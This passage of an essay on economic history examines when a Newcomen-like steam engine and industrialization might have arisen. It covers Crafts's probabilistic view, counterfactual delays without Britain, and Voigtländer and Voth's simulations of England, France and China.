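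Others came closer to Savery's pump. In 1606 the Spanish engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz patented a way to push water out of mines with steam, though he did not use the suction created by cooling the steam. In 1622 Isaac Beeckman sketched a device much like Savery's that used air instead of steam. The gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff tried to raise water by suction on a large scale near London in the late 1630s, and in 1653 Jean François published a description of a seemingly identical device that used condensing steam. Howes thinks someone could eventually have developed a Newcomen-like engine from Savery's pump alone, without the experiments of Torricelli, Guericke or Papin.

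His examples show that people could discover suction by cooling without understanding it, but they are weaker evidence that someone could have gone on to build a powerful engine. De Caus's fountain worked mainly by heating and cooling air, and dry air that cools from 60°C to 20°C loses only about 12% of its volume, whereas steam loses nearly all of it. Kalthoff and William Petty, who tried a similar scheme in 1649, both hoped to drain mines but ran into the 34-foot limit. Inventors who thought that nature was pulling the water up lacked a reason to try a wide piston, which knowing that the atmosphere was pushing would have given them.

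Starting from Newcomen's engine, Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, goes further and argues that the Industrial Revolution could not have happened without the Scientific Revolution. That is probably too strong for the engine itself, since people could have arrived at a piston through repeated trials without scientific theory, though it would probably have taken longer.

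### An engine that burned too much coal

The early engines were also inefficient, turning only 1/300 of the heat in their fuel into work, according to the University of Houston. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, puts their consumption at 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, so a 5.5-horsepower engine running day and night would burn about 2.7 tonnes a day.

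Allen argues that such an engine paid only where fuel was very cheap and the work valuable, which in practice meant coal mines. A mine did not have to pay to transport its fuel, and it could burn scraps of coal it could not sell. Britain had most of Europe's coal mines and most of the engines, and Belgium came second in both. Engineers elsewhere knew about the engine and could have hired British mechanics to install it, so ignorance doesn't explain why they rarely did.

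British engineers later cut coal consumption to 2 pounds per horsepower-hour. Leaving aside the cost of the engine, that made steam worth using at coal prices 22 times as high. But the improvements came from decades of work on engines already in use, so an engine invented where fuel was expensive might never have been widely used.

The second part of Allen's argument concerns wages. Jason Crawford's essay *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, published by The Roots of Progress, summarizes his figures. In the eighteenth century, labourers in London and Amsterdam earned more than twice as much as those in other major cities. Their pay could buy about four times the bare necessities, while workers in Vienna, Delhi and Beijing earned little more than subsistence. Expensive labour and cheap coal gave the British an unusually strong reason to replace workers with machines.

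Judy Stephenson found that building workers' wages were 20 to 30% lower than Allen's sources suggest, because contractors kept part of the payment. This gap matters less for mine pumps than for spinning machines, because mines often used horses for pumping and the coal was nearly free. Howes objects that high wages alone don't make anyone invent a labour-saving machine. Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, calls Britain a very unlikely candidate to invent the steam engine, whatever its advantages in using one. Much of the science behind the engine was Italian, German, Dutch or French.

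Crawford accepts that fuel prices and wages influenced where and when people adopted steam, but doubts that industrialization depended on them. Agriculture, navigation, materials and health were all improving at about the same time, and cheap coal can't explain all of these improvements. In *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* (The Roots of Progress), he imagines a Britain with little coal and finds it implausible that the world would still be pre-industrial 300 or 1,000 years later.

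This is a good argument that industrialization would have come eventually, but it is consistent with a delay of 200 years. Crawford also says that prices and wages can help explain why mechanization happened when it did. He and Allen therefore disagree less about the date of the steam engine than about the causes of progress in general. Savery's pump is some evidence that steam power could have survived without coal mines, since people installed it across Europe for fountains, saltworks and town water supplies. But these markets were small, and steam engines might have improved much more slowly if they had depended on them.

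### Inventions that came late

Even with knowledge, craft and demand in place, an invention can take a long time to appear. In *Or, Why wasn't the Telegraph Invented Earlier?*, Howes looks at semaphore, which sends messages by visible signals. In the second century BCE, the Greek historian Polybius described spelling out words with two groups of torches. In 1616 Franz Kessler published a design for a shuttered lamp that flashed letters in code, and in 1684 Robert Hooke proposed hanging up large signs for people to read through telescopes. But no mechanical telegraph came into wide use until Claude Chappe built his network in France in the 1790s.

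Crawford thinks telescopes explain much of the delay in signalling at sea, because sailors needed them to make out distant flags. But telescopes appeared in 1608, more than 180 years before Chappe. Cornish fishermen in the 1660s also signalled without them, holding up signs on a high scaffold to direct boats towards shoals of fish. Howes blames a shortage of inventors, particularly ones interested in communication. If the chance of invention in any given year was only 0.5%, the average wait would have been 200 years.

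Such long delays seem unusual. Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate how early a wide range of inventions could have appeared. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most came fairly soon after they became possible. The aeroplane was feasible from the late 1880s and flew in 1903, but the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late. Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, considers delays of several decades normal for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries normal before that.

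### The earliest and latest plausible dates

A rough calculation can show how much the date of a Newcomen-like engine might have varied. The science took 50 years, from 1640 to Papin's steam-driven piston in 1690, and the craft took another 22, from Papin's model to the engine of 1712. This assumes that these were the average waits and that each step had a constant hazard rate.

If history were rerun from 1640, the engine would then arrive in 1712 on average, with a standard deviation of about 55 years. In nine reruns out of ten, it would arrive between about 1652 and 1819. If history were rerun from 1700, with the science done, the average date would be 1722, with a standard deviation of 22 years, and nine reruns out of ten would fall between 1701 and 1766. This second average is later than 1712 because, with a constant hazard rate, the ten years already spent without success don't shorten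 the remaining wait.

Some of these dates are implausible. Newcomen took about a decade to develop his engine, so an engine in 1701 is unlikely, and one in 1652 would have required someone to add a piston to Kalthoff's device almost immediately. The latest dates are also less likely, since the hazard rate probably rose during the eighteenth century as coal mining expanded and more people became inventors. The ranges in the table are therefore adjusted by judgement.

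| Starting point | Earliest plausible date | Latest plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| 1640 | 1655 | 1790 |
| 1700 | 1705 | 1750 |

Both ranges assume that British coal mining keeps growing and that no war or patent dispute stops work on engines for decades. The average waits are also estimated from a single history, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The range narrows from 135 years to 45 mainly because the necessary science was known by 1700. In 1640 an inventor might have spent years on bigger suction pumps without learning why they failed. Once people understood air pressure, they could calculate the force a piston of a given size would provide, and Guericke had shown that the force was large. This gave several people the same goal. According to *How Innovation Works*, Papin was discussing engines for raising water with the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz in 1698, the year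 Savery patented his pump. In the late 1710s John Theophilus Desaguliers and Willem 's Gravesande made Savery's design much more efficient. If Newcomen had died young, any of them might have built a similar engine, though they would still have had to make a large piston seal well and cool the steam quickly.

The relative spread nevertheless rises, from about 0.76 in 1640 to 1 in 1700, because only one step remains. An observer in 1700 who knew all about Papin and Savery could reasonably have expected a practical engine within a few decades, but would have had little reason to favor 1710 over 1740.

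## Why industrialization began in Britain in the eighteenth century

Newcomen's engine had been draining mines for half a century before Britain began to industrialize. Many economic historians date the start to two cotton-spinning machines, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of about 1764 and Richard Arkwright's water frame of 1769. Both could spin many threads at once. The water frame needed more power than a worker could supply, so spinning moved from cottages into factories.

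The economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued in *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (Crafts 1975, revised 1977) that if invention is partly a matter of luck, industrializing first doesn't show that a country had the best chance of doing so. He therefore thought it was a mistake to explain Britain's lead, as historians long had, by looking for something that Britain had and its neighbours lacked, such as better farms, more skilled workers or a different national character.

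### One race between two countries

Crafts gives the example of a 1930s football match in which Walsall, a small club, beat Arsenal 2–0. One win does not show that Walsall would have won most of a long series of games, and the same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose that from 1740 someone in Britain has a 2% chance each year of inventing a good spinning machine, and someone in France has a 3% chance. France is more likely to get there first, but if history were rerun many times, Britain would still come first in about 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%, of the reruns. Historians in those reruns would look for a British advantage to explain the result, and some of the features they listed might have held Britain back.

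Britain's industrializing first is still some evidence that it had a better chance than France. Someone who thought it equally likely that Britain had twice France's chance or half of it should, after learning that Britain was first, be 67% confident that Britain had the better chance. Crafts therefore goes slightly too far when he says that we can infer nothing about the earlier odds, but a move from 50% to 67% is weak support for a theory. Britain's growing lead after 1770 shouldn't be counted as a series of independent successes, because one decisive invention can make the next ones much more likely.

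France had a real chance of industrializing first. French inventors came very close to Hargreaves's spinning jenny at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s, and France granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century. Crafts also reproduces estimates by the economist Walt Rostow, and the table shows some of them.

| | France 1700 | France 1780 | Britain 1700 | Britain 1780 |
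|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Iron output (thousand tons) | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Cotton used (million pounds) | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Income per head (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

Income per head grew at almost the same rate in Britain and France, and by 1780 France made more iron and used more cotton. But France had nearly three times as many people, and Britain used almost twice as much cotton per head, though British spinners had by then been using the jenny for more than a decade. Given these rough estimates, it is easy to imagine France industrializing first, although they don't make it the more likely country to have done so.

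### Deep causes and luck

Rostow answered Crafts in a 1978 comment titled "No Random Walk". He had earlier argued that Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of entrepreneurs ready to use the results. That more effort improves a country's odds is already part of Crafts's argument, which treats invention as a search. Economic incentives affect how hard people search, existing knowledge affects what they can find, and luck affects when they find it. Crafts defended this view the same year in *Entrepreneurship and a Probabilistic View of the British Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 1978).

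Rostow and Crafts held similar views on timing. Rostow wrote in 1973 that without Britain, industrialization would have begun elsewhere in Europe or in the United States, again with cotton, and that it "probably would not have been long delayed". Crafts separates the question of why Britain came first from why the inventions came in the eighteenth century. He suggests that in 1700 it might have been almost certain that somebody somewhere would make them by 1800. Whether he is right depends on how likely the inventions were in any given year. If the chance was 5% a year for all countries combined, the probability of having them by 1800 would be 99%. If the actual wait of about 70 years from 1700 was the average, it would be only 76%.

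The historian David Landes reopened the dispute in 1994. He argued, in Mokyr's summary, that major events in economic history must have deep causes rooted in the structure of a society. Landes had earlier pointed to how slowly the French adopted new methods, even after the British had shown that they worked. Crafts objected to using this as evidence of France's earlier chances, because French manufacturers now had to compete with an established British industry, and revolution and war disrupted their trade. He also argued that the conditions that help a country adopt a foreign machine may differ from those that help it invent one.

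Landes continued the exchange in *Some further thoughts on accident in history* (Landes 1995). In *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?* (Crafts 1995), Crafts accepted that modern growth theory implies that eighteenth-century Britain had more potential for growth than France. But he still treated the major inventions as shocks outside the theory, which leaves the timing of the acceleration hard to explain. His later survey, *Industrialization: Why Britain Got There First* (Crafts 2014), discusses the advantages that helped British productivity grow.

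Landes's deep causes are compatible with a good deal of luck in the date, because they can raise the hazard rate without fixing the year in which industrialization begins. Even if they held the combined rate for all countries at exactly 5% a year in every rerun of history, the wait would average 20 years, with a standard deviation of 20 years.

### Seventy years, three hundred years or never

In Marginal Revolution's *How long until another Industrial Revolution would have taken place?* (2017), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether, if Britain had failed to industrialize, Japan or Bohemia would have done so seventy years later, three hundred years later, or not at all.

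Each answer corresponds to a belief about how much of the world's chance of industrializing lay in Britain. Let W be the average wait with Britain in the race, and let s be Britain's share of the combined hazard rate. Without Britain, the remaining countries have a share of 1 − s, so the average wait becomes W ÷ (1 − s), and

delay = W × s ÷ (1 − s)

If the average wait for industrialization from 1700 was 70 years, Cowen's answer that it would have come 70 years later without Britain implies that Britain had half of the world's chance of starting it in any given year. A delay of 300 years implies that Britain had 81% of that chance, and "never" implies that it had all of it. In the example where Britain has a 2% chance each year and France has 3%, losing Britain delays the invention by only 13 years on average.

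Britain's success by itself rules out almost none of these answers. Someone who starts out thinking that every value of s between 0 and 100% is equally likely, and then learns only that Britain came first, should give even odds that the average delay would have exceeded 170 years and be 90% confident that it would have been between about 20 and 2,700 years. The formula also assumes that hazard rates are constant and that rivals' chances don't depend on Britain. The delay would be shorter if rivals' chances were rising through the eighteenth century, and longer if rivals relied on British ideas.

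Cowen leans towards a long delay. He thinks only China and the lands shaped by Rome were ever in a position to industrialize, and he worries that societies can reach dead ends. The Aztecs had a great capital city and burned coal, but as far as he can tell they came nowhere near using it to drive machines, because sunlight met most of their needs. In places such as the uplands of Southeast Asia, people resisted large states so effectively that no state on the scale of Rome or China could form.

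These dead ends mostly concern whether industrialization would have happened without Europe. Cowen's more optimistic point is more relevant to whether the rest of Europe would have industrialized without Britain. From the late Middle Ages, people in Italy, Flanders and Germany made rapid progress in painting, papermaking, goldsmithing, musical instruments and musical notation. People across much of Europe could therefore produce many complex innovations at once well before 1700.

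England industrialized 200 years before China, a gap nearly three times as long as the wait from 1700 to the water frame, though some historians doubt that such delays matter. In *Culture and the Great Escape*, a handbook chapter on cultural explanations of industrialization, Voth observes that the gap is only 0.02% of a million years of human evolution.

### What the main explanations imply for the date

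Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth through technological progress requires. In *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (Mokyr 2002), he begins by observing that earlier waves of invention had always petered out. Fifteenth-century Europeans, for example, developed printing, blast furnaces and better ships, yet living standards for most people stayed low for another three centuries. The new machines of 1760 to 1800 could have been another such wave, but improvement sped up after 1820, with the self-acting spinning mule, the hot-blast furnace and later the telegraph.

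Mokyr argues that the transition happened because people increasingly understood why their techniques worked. People can improve a technique by trial and error without understanding it, but they soon run out of useful changes to try. Understanding the underlying phenomenon helps them see what else to change and where else to apply the technique. Better techniques then lead to new knowledge, which improves the techniques again. On this account, a French spinning jenny would not have started the transition without scientists and craftsmen in France who kept improving on it.

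Much of this knowledge came from outside Britain. Mokyr gives the example of the telegraph, which depended on the electric battery, an Italian invention, and on the Danish physicist Hans Oersted's discovery in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle. Mokyr thinks Britain was especially good at putting such ideas to use, but a Europe without Britain would have kept most of the science. Industrialization might then have come several decades or a century later. He is much more pessimistic about a world without Europe. He expects that trade and good government would have brought periods of slow growth, which wars or rising populations would have undone.

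Voth finds the link between science and early industry hard to demonstrate. Eighteenth-century Britain had plenty of clubs and public lectures, but many lectures covered subjects with little practical use at the time, such as electricity. Practical advances also often came before the theory that explained them. Voth prefers to study everyday culture, such as late marriage, which held back population growth, and the discipline that schools, armies and factories imposed on workers. These customs vary from place to place, which makes their effects easier to measure. Many of them were common across north-western Europe. If they were decisive, Britain's neighbours were well placed to industrialize too, but a Europe that had never acquired them could have taken centuries longer to do so.

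Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), put more weight on geography. He argued that people in the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, lived about as well as the English until the late eighteenth century. But England's coal lay close to its cities and workshops, while most of China's lay far from the delta. England also got cotton and sugar from American plantations, which saved land at home. He estimated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have required 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the farmland Britain had.

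Europe would still have had coal and overseas trade if Britain had failed to industrialize. Belgium and the Ruhr also had coal. O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, stresses how heavily the British state invested in a navy to promote and support overseas trade. If Britain had lost its naval wars, France would probably have taken over much of that trade. Manufacturers also didn't need their own country to rule the plantations that supplied them. By 1830 Britain bought most of its cotton from the United States, which had been independent for half a century. Pomeranz's argument therefore implies a long delay for China but perhaps a much shorter one for Europe.

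The historian Bret Devereaux thinks industrialization depended on a narrower set of conditions. The British had cleared much of their woodland and heated their homes with coal, so they dug mines deep enough to flood. At a coal mine, even a very inefficient steam engine was worth running to pump out the water. Engineers then spent decades improving the engine, until James Watt and others made it turn a wheel smoothly. By that time, Britain had a large textile industry with machines the engine could drive. If any of these conditions had been missing, the improvements might have stopped.

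Few places met all of Devereaux's conditions, and Belgium is the best alternative to Britain. But mechanized spinning did not require steam, since the mill that Arkwright built at Cromford in 1771 ran on water. Other countries with fast rivers and cheap cotton could have had spinning factories too. Water power would eventually have run short, so Devereaux's argument implies a long delay for an economy based on coal and steam, and a shorter one for mechanized spinning.

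The table turns these arguments into rough ranges. The ranges are judgements, since none of these writers gives a figure.

| Explanation | Likeliest successor | Delay without Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Luck between similar economies | France | 10–50 years |
| Useful knowledge | France, the Low Countries or Germany | 30–100 years |
| Coal and colonies | Belgium or Germany | 50–200 years |
| A narrow path through coal and textiles | Belgium, or possibly nobody | 100 years to many centuries |

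### If William III's invasion had failed

The sociologist Jack Goldstone has described an alternative history in which industrialization never happens. In November 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange landed in England with an army and drove out the Catholic king, James II. In Goldstone's version, the wind in the Channel changes and William's fleet never arrives. Randall Collins, another sociologist, sets out the rest of this chain of events and tests it in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History* (Collins 2004).

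The chain of events begins with the wind, but bad weather in November might only have delayed William. A storm had already driven him back to port that autumn, and he repaired the damage and sailed again within weeks. A defeat at sea would have been harder to recover from, so a failed invasion is plausible, though it would probably have taken more than a change in the wind.

James would then have had to defeat Parliament for good, and Collins doubts that he could have. English kings had few officials of their own and relied on local landowners to run the country, and a century of hostility to Catholicism had given many of them a reason to resist. James was also 55 and died in 1701. He had a baby son, so a Catholic dynasty was possible, but it would have faced repeated revolts and shortages of money.

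Goldstone's argument next requires a Catholic monarchy to suppress the political freedom that, in his account, encouraged both experimental science and business. This link is weak. Catholic France had an absolute monarchy and still had excellent scientists and many patents, and its inventors twice came close to inventing the spinning jenny. James had also suspended the laws against Protestant dissenters, such as the Baptist Newcomen, in 1687. Goldstone could reply that a secure king might have withdrawn that tolerance, as Louis XIV did in France in 1685.

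The next link is that without that freedom, the English would not have developed the steam engine. This is more plausible than the previous link, because few people were working on engines and a civil war or an unfriendly government could easily have interrupted them. However, Papin built his 1690 model in Germany, so at least one line of work would have continued.

The weakest step is the last, in which no other country ever industrializes. Goldstone argues that industrialization required scientists, craftsmen and entrepreneurs to work closely together, and that China and Japan had no such networks. In *The Divergence of Cultures* (Goldstone 2010), he accepts that the major states of Europe and Asia otherwise had much in common in this period, which is partly why he considers the British combination so important. Collins replies that scientific networks existed across Europe, at various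 times in the Islamic world and occasionally in China, and that entrepreneurs were common too. He doubts that such networks and entrepreneurs could have come together only once in many thousands of years.

A chain like this becomes less likely with every link, even when each one seems reasonable. Suppose the invasion fails, and there is then a 50% chance that James founds a lasting dynasty, a 40% chance that the dynasty masters Parliament, a 40% chance that this seriously damages English science and business, and a 30% chance that nobody else fills the gap for 200 years. The whole chain then has a 2.4% chance. If only the full chain causes a delay, the average delay is about 5 years, but the standard deviation is about 31 years. An unlikely chain can therefore widen the range of dates considerably while hardly moving the average.

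Collins estimates from changes in political borders over the centuries that a surprising victory or defeat can hold back the larger trend for 30 to 50 years. If that applied to industrialization, the failure of William's invasion would have delayed it to the early nineteenth century at the latest. But an estimate based on borders may not hold for inventions, and Collins says that nobody yet understands economic change well enough to rule out real bottlenecks. His main argument is that the right combination would have come together "sooner or later", which is compatible with a delay of 300 years.

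### How far to trust expert counterfactuals

Writers of counterfactual history tend to choose events that are easy to imagine going differently. Collins cites a survey of 500 books on historical turning points, in which 32% concerned battles and wars, 25% elections or other political decisions, and only 7% whether a particular technology was invented. Slow changes in trade, skills or family life hardly appear, because there was no single day on which they could have failed. The literature could therefore make history look more dependent on dramatic accidents than it was.

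Experts' theories also influence which near misses they accept. Tetlock (1998) found that experts rejected scenarios in which history nearly went differently when these threatened their preferred explanation of the past, but when their own forecasts failed, they readily accepted that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. Both tendencies were strongest among experts who disliked ambiguity. A similar divide may affect the study of industrialization, where Broadberry (2011) notes continuing tension between growth theorists and historians over the role of contingency.

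Tetlock and Lebow also tested whether the way they asked a question could change an expert's mind. In one experiment, experts estimated how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was to end peacefully, or more violently, at successive points in the crisis. Some also considered the violent endings in detail, divided by how many people died, how far the fighting spread and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Thinking through these endings made violence seem more likely and peace less inevitable. Tetlock and Lebow found the same effect when they asked about the rise of the West and divided the alternatives to Western dominance in a similar way.

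The experts' separate estimates for particular alternatives often added up to more than their estimate for all the alternatives together. For example, an expert might give a 25% chance to "some violent ending" but 8% to each of six particular ones, which makes 48%. The two figures can't both be right. The 25% may be too low because the expert had not thought of every way the crisis could go wrong, or the 48% may be too high because people tend to think an outcome is more likely when a detailed story makes it easy to picture.

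Experts could misjudge the timing of industrialization in either direction, depending on how the question is asked. Asking whether the world would still have industrialized by 1900 without Britain encourages experts to rely on the theory they already hold. Asking them to imagine a Catholic England, a French victory in 1763 and a Belgium without engineers makes a long delay seem more likely than it was. Imagining successful rivals in equal detail, such as a French spinning jenny in 1775 or a Belgian steam industry in 1820, could make a short delay seem too likely. One safeguard is to ask for both kinds of estimate and require the probabilities to add up to 100%, which at least shows how much an expert's answer depends on the question.

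In 1975, Crafts suggested simulating each economy many times, with chance affecting its technological progress. Voigtländer and Voth built a probabilistic model of this kind in *Why England?* (2006).

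## Simulated industrializations of England, France and China

Voigtländer and Voth started their model with the English economy of 1700 and simulated the next 150 years 1,000 times, each with different random harvests. They then put in values for France and China to see whether those countries could have moved as many people into manufacturing as England. The only luck in the model is the weather, whereas Crafts had been thinking mainly of luck in invention.

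### From a good harvest to more machines

The simulated economy has two sectors, farming and manufacturing. People need a minimum amount of food before they buy anything else. If c is the cost of that minimum and e is what a person spends in total, the share that goes on food is

food share = α + (1 − α) · c/e

where α is the share that a very rich person would spend on food, set at 0.3. With c set at 1, someone who spends 1.1 buys manufactured goods worth 0.07. If spending rises by 10%, to 1.21, those purchases rise to 0.147. When most people live just above subsistence, a good harvest can therefore more than double the demand for manufactures.

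Output in the two sectors is

food = Aₐ · K^(φε) · Kₐ^φ · Nₐ^μ · L^(1−φ−μ)

manufactures = Aₘ · K^(ηε) · Kₘ^η · Nₘ^(1−η)

K is the country's total capital, such as tools and machines. Kₐ and Nₐ are the capital and workers in farming, Kₘ and Nₘ are those in manufacturing, and L is land. Aₐ and Aₘ stand for other influences on productivity. The exponents φ (0.25) and η (0.35) give the weight of capital in each sector, and μ (0.4) gives the weight of labour in farming.

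The most important parameter is ε, set at 1.25, which measures how much a larger total capital stock raises everyone's productivity. Voigtländer and Voth reason that more capital means more kinds of specialized machine and more chances for skilled craftsmen to improve them. Doubling the country's capital raises productivity by 35% in manufacturing and 24% in farming, on top of what the extra machines produce directly.

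Farming productivity improves by 0.15% a year, and the weather multiplies it by a random factor z:

ln z this year = θ · ln z last year + u

Here u is a new random shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that persists, about 0.6 in England. Good years carry over into the next because they leave more seed and stored grain. A run of good years raises incomes and the demand for manufactures, and people invest more. The extra capital makes both sectors more productive, and some of that gain lasts after harvests return to normal.

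### Why the birth rate matters

A growing population can cancel these gains by spreading land and capital over more people. Economists call this the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus. In the model,

population growth = (1 + b) · s − 1

where b is the net birth rate and s is the share of people who survive. Everyone survives if average consumption is above the minimum. If it is 3% below, 3% of people die.

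In England, couples married later in bad times and fewer women married at all, so births fell before people starved. Voigtländer and Voth estimated that a 10% rise in income above its 1700 level added only about 0.28 percentage points to yearly population growth, and that this response peaked when incomes were 40% higher. Capital could therefore grow faster than the population. Where the birth rate is high and fixed, a better harvest mostly lets more people survive, and income soon falls back to subsistence.

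A richer country can industrialize despite faster population growth. Leaving out harvest shocks, Voigtländer and Voth calculate that a country with 23% of its workers in manufacturing could have industrialized with population growth of up to 3.7% a year. With 10% in manufacturing, the limit was 0.6%.

### Fitting the model to three countries

For England, Voigtländer and Voth estimated the harvest shocks from real wages between 1600 and 1780. They based ε on how fast capital and productivity grew in just four periods between 1700 and 1860, and they concede that higher productivity could have caused the investment, rather than the reverse. Without harvest shocks, the fitted model comes close to English history, with slow growth at first, a population that triples by 1850 and income per person that roughly doubles. This match shows that the mechanism could have produced the English record,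 but it isn't an independent test, because many of the model's settings come from the same 150 years.

For the other two countries, they changed the values in this table.

| | England | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in manufacturing in 1700 | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Consumption relative to the minimum | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Net birth rate per year | 0.29%, rising with income | 0.32%, fixed | 4%, fixed |
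| Standard deviation of new harvest shocks | 7.5% | 13% | 7.5% or 13% |

The workforce figures leave out services. The figures for France and China are estimated from the share of people living in towns, on the assumption that this share was related to manufacturing in the same way as in Britain.

### What the runs produced

The English runs varied widely, and many ended in 1850 as much as a third below England's actual results. The real economy did better than most of the simulated ones, helped by good harvests in the 1740s. Random weather also slowed growth, from 0.56% a year without shocks to 0.34% in the median run. Bad harvests killed people and used up capital, and good harvests made food cheap relative to machines, so the same savings bought fewer machines.

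The table gives the median results for England, including three tests in which Voigtländer and Voth changed one feature at a time.

| Simulated England | Yearly growth in income per person | Workers in manufacturing in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0.34% | 49.1% |
| Without the Poor Law | 0.33% | 48.4% |
| With China's starting levels | 0.13% | 28.2% |
| With China's birth rate | −0.15% | 4.6% |

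Simulated France had an average of 36.5% of its workers in manufacturing by 1850, and its income grew less than half as fast as England's. Voigtländer and Voth put the probability that France would have moved into manufacturing faster than Britain below 25%. They give this figure only in the abstract and don't say whether they compared the French runs with simulated English runs or with England's actual record. They attribute France's disadvantage partly to its birth rate, but the model fixes that rate at a level close to England's in 1700 and below England's once English incomes rose. France's disadvantage in the model must therefore come mainly from its lower starting income and more variable harvests.

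China had almost no chance of industrializing in the simulations. Its income usually fell, and even its best run was clearly worse than England's worst. The choice of harvest shocks made no difference. These results suggest that luck partly explains Britain's lead over France but not its lead over China.

The Old Poor Law was England's system of parish relief, which at its peak paid out 2.5% of national income and reached more than 11% of the population. Voigtländer and Voth tested whether it helped by keeping poor people well enough fed to work. In the runs without it, anyone who was going to starve in a bad year also stopped working. Removing relief hardly changed the median result, although growth above 0.6% a year became rarer. English incomes were already high enough in 1700 to make such crises uncommon, and after a crisis the survivors had more land each. The test covers only this one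 effect. All households in the model are identical, so it can't show what happened when the rich paid and the poor bought more.

### Three versions, three probabilities

In a draft first issued in 2005, Voigtländer and Voth had used a different model. Firms paid a large fixed cost, based on the price of steam engines, to adopt modern methods, which was worthwhile only if the poor as well as the rich could afford their goods. Once enough firms had switched, industrial inputs became cheaper and other firms followed, a process economists call a "big push". In this model, England had a nearly 100% chance of industrializing within a century of 1780, France had a 20% chance, and China had a chance of less than one in 1,000.

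The 20% is France's chance of industrializing at all within a century, not its chance of doing so before England. The draft describes an English start within 50 years as very likely. If that means 90%, and each country had a constant yearly chance of starting until it did, England would have industrialized before France in roughly 95% of reruns.

In a later draft, Voigtländer and Voth replaced the big-push model with one that has many kinds of machine, and put the chance that France would have had the larger manufacturing workforce at less than 30%. The published version lowered this to less than 25%. Neither abstract gives a reason for the last change, and small adjustments to the model's settings could account for a few percentage points. The larger difference, from roughly 5% to below 30%, came from changing both the theory of how industrialization works and the definition of success.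 The same two economists made all these estimates within about two years, so the 25% is best read as meaning that France was less likely to come out ahead but had a real chance.

The two versions differ even more about when France industrializes. In one, France has a 20% chance of industrializing per century, which at a constant hazard rate means an average wait of about 450 years. In the published model, a typical France industrializes slowly from the start and more than doubles its manufacturing share by 1850. Both versions put England ahead of France.

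### How much the settings decide

Voigtländer and Voth's simulations assume that income above subsistence leads to investment, and investment to better technology. *Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2015) gives one reason to doubt this. It compared 42 English counties between 1760 and 1830 and found that only low-wage areas industrialized. This doesn't refute the model, since a mill in a poor county could sell to richer ones, but it does suggest that high local incomes did not attract industry.

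France's starting values may also be too low. According to the essay *If not Britain, where?*, a thesis by Leonardo Ridolfi shows that the French were much richer before 1789 than historians had thought. In a model where a little extra income can double the demand for manufactures, a higher starting income could raise France's chances considerably.

The result for China depends heavily on the fixed birth rate of 4%, since the same rate ruins England's chances of industrializing in the simulation. Voigtländer and Voth took that rate from the period just before China's modern fall in births, long after 1700. Mokyr and Voth, in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, note that the Chinese also limited family size, through infanticide, though less effectively than Europeans did by marrying late. A birth rate that responded even slightly to hardship would have given China better odds, though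 its low starting income would still have held it back. The model also can't explain why birth rates differed. If history were rerun from 1300 instead of 1700, late marriage might not have become common in England.

Voigtländer and Voth also tested how much some of the settings mattered in simulations of England without harvest shocks. Removing the steady improvement in farming, and strengthening the effect of capital to compensate, lowered the share of workers in manufacturing in 1850 from 57% to 50%. Giving capital more weight in manufacturing and less in farming lowered it to 45%. The larger drop is about as big as the gap between a typical simulated England and a typical simulated France. The same changes would have affected France too, so the order of the two countries is probably more reliable than their simulated manufacturing shares.

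Finally, the simulations assume that each country develops alone, without trade or borrowed machines. Voigtländer and Voth defend this for England by calculating that demand at home accounted for 78% of the growth in output between 1750 and 1850. The assumption is harder to defend when comparing rival countries, because once one had cotton mills, its neighbours could copy the machines but also had to compete with its cheap cloth. Simulating each country separately also leaves out shocks that hit both England and France, such as a cold summer across north-western Europe. If harvests in the two countries rose and fell together, luck would less often have put France ahead of England, but the date of England's industrialization would have varied just as much.

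### From growth rates to dates

The published results are growth rates and workforce shares, so any dates must be extrapolated. At the median growth rate of 0.34% a year, English income per person would have doubled from its 1700 level by about 1904. In a very lucky run, with growth of 0.6% a year, it would have doubled by about 1816. Growth in the model speeds up over time, so 1904 is probably somewhat too late. Even so, harvests alone could have shifted the doubling date by several decades, and the model leaves out chance in invention, war and politics.

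The French delay is also a matter of decades. If France's manufacturing share kept rising in a straight line, it would reach the median English level for 1850 in about 1940, or somewhat earlier if growth sped up. An England that began with Chinese incomes but kept its own birth rate would have reached its actual 1700 share of workers in manufacturing in about 1805, a century late. With China's birth rate, it would have moved further away from industrializing, so in this model a high fixed birth rate can prevent the transition rather than just delay it.

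### Lucky draws in investment

In an earlier model by Acemoglu and Zilibotti (1997), luck comes from investment. As Mokyr and Voth explain it, new technology requires large projects, but households want to spread their savings to limit risk. A poor society can afford only a few such projects, so people keep much of their money in safe investments that earn little. In each period, the chance of a good return equals the share of all possible projects that the society can fund. Success is therefore unlikely at first, but each success pays for more projects, which makes further success more likely.

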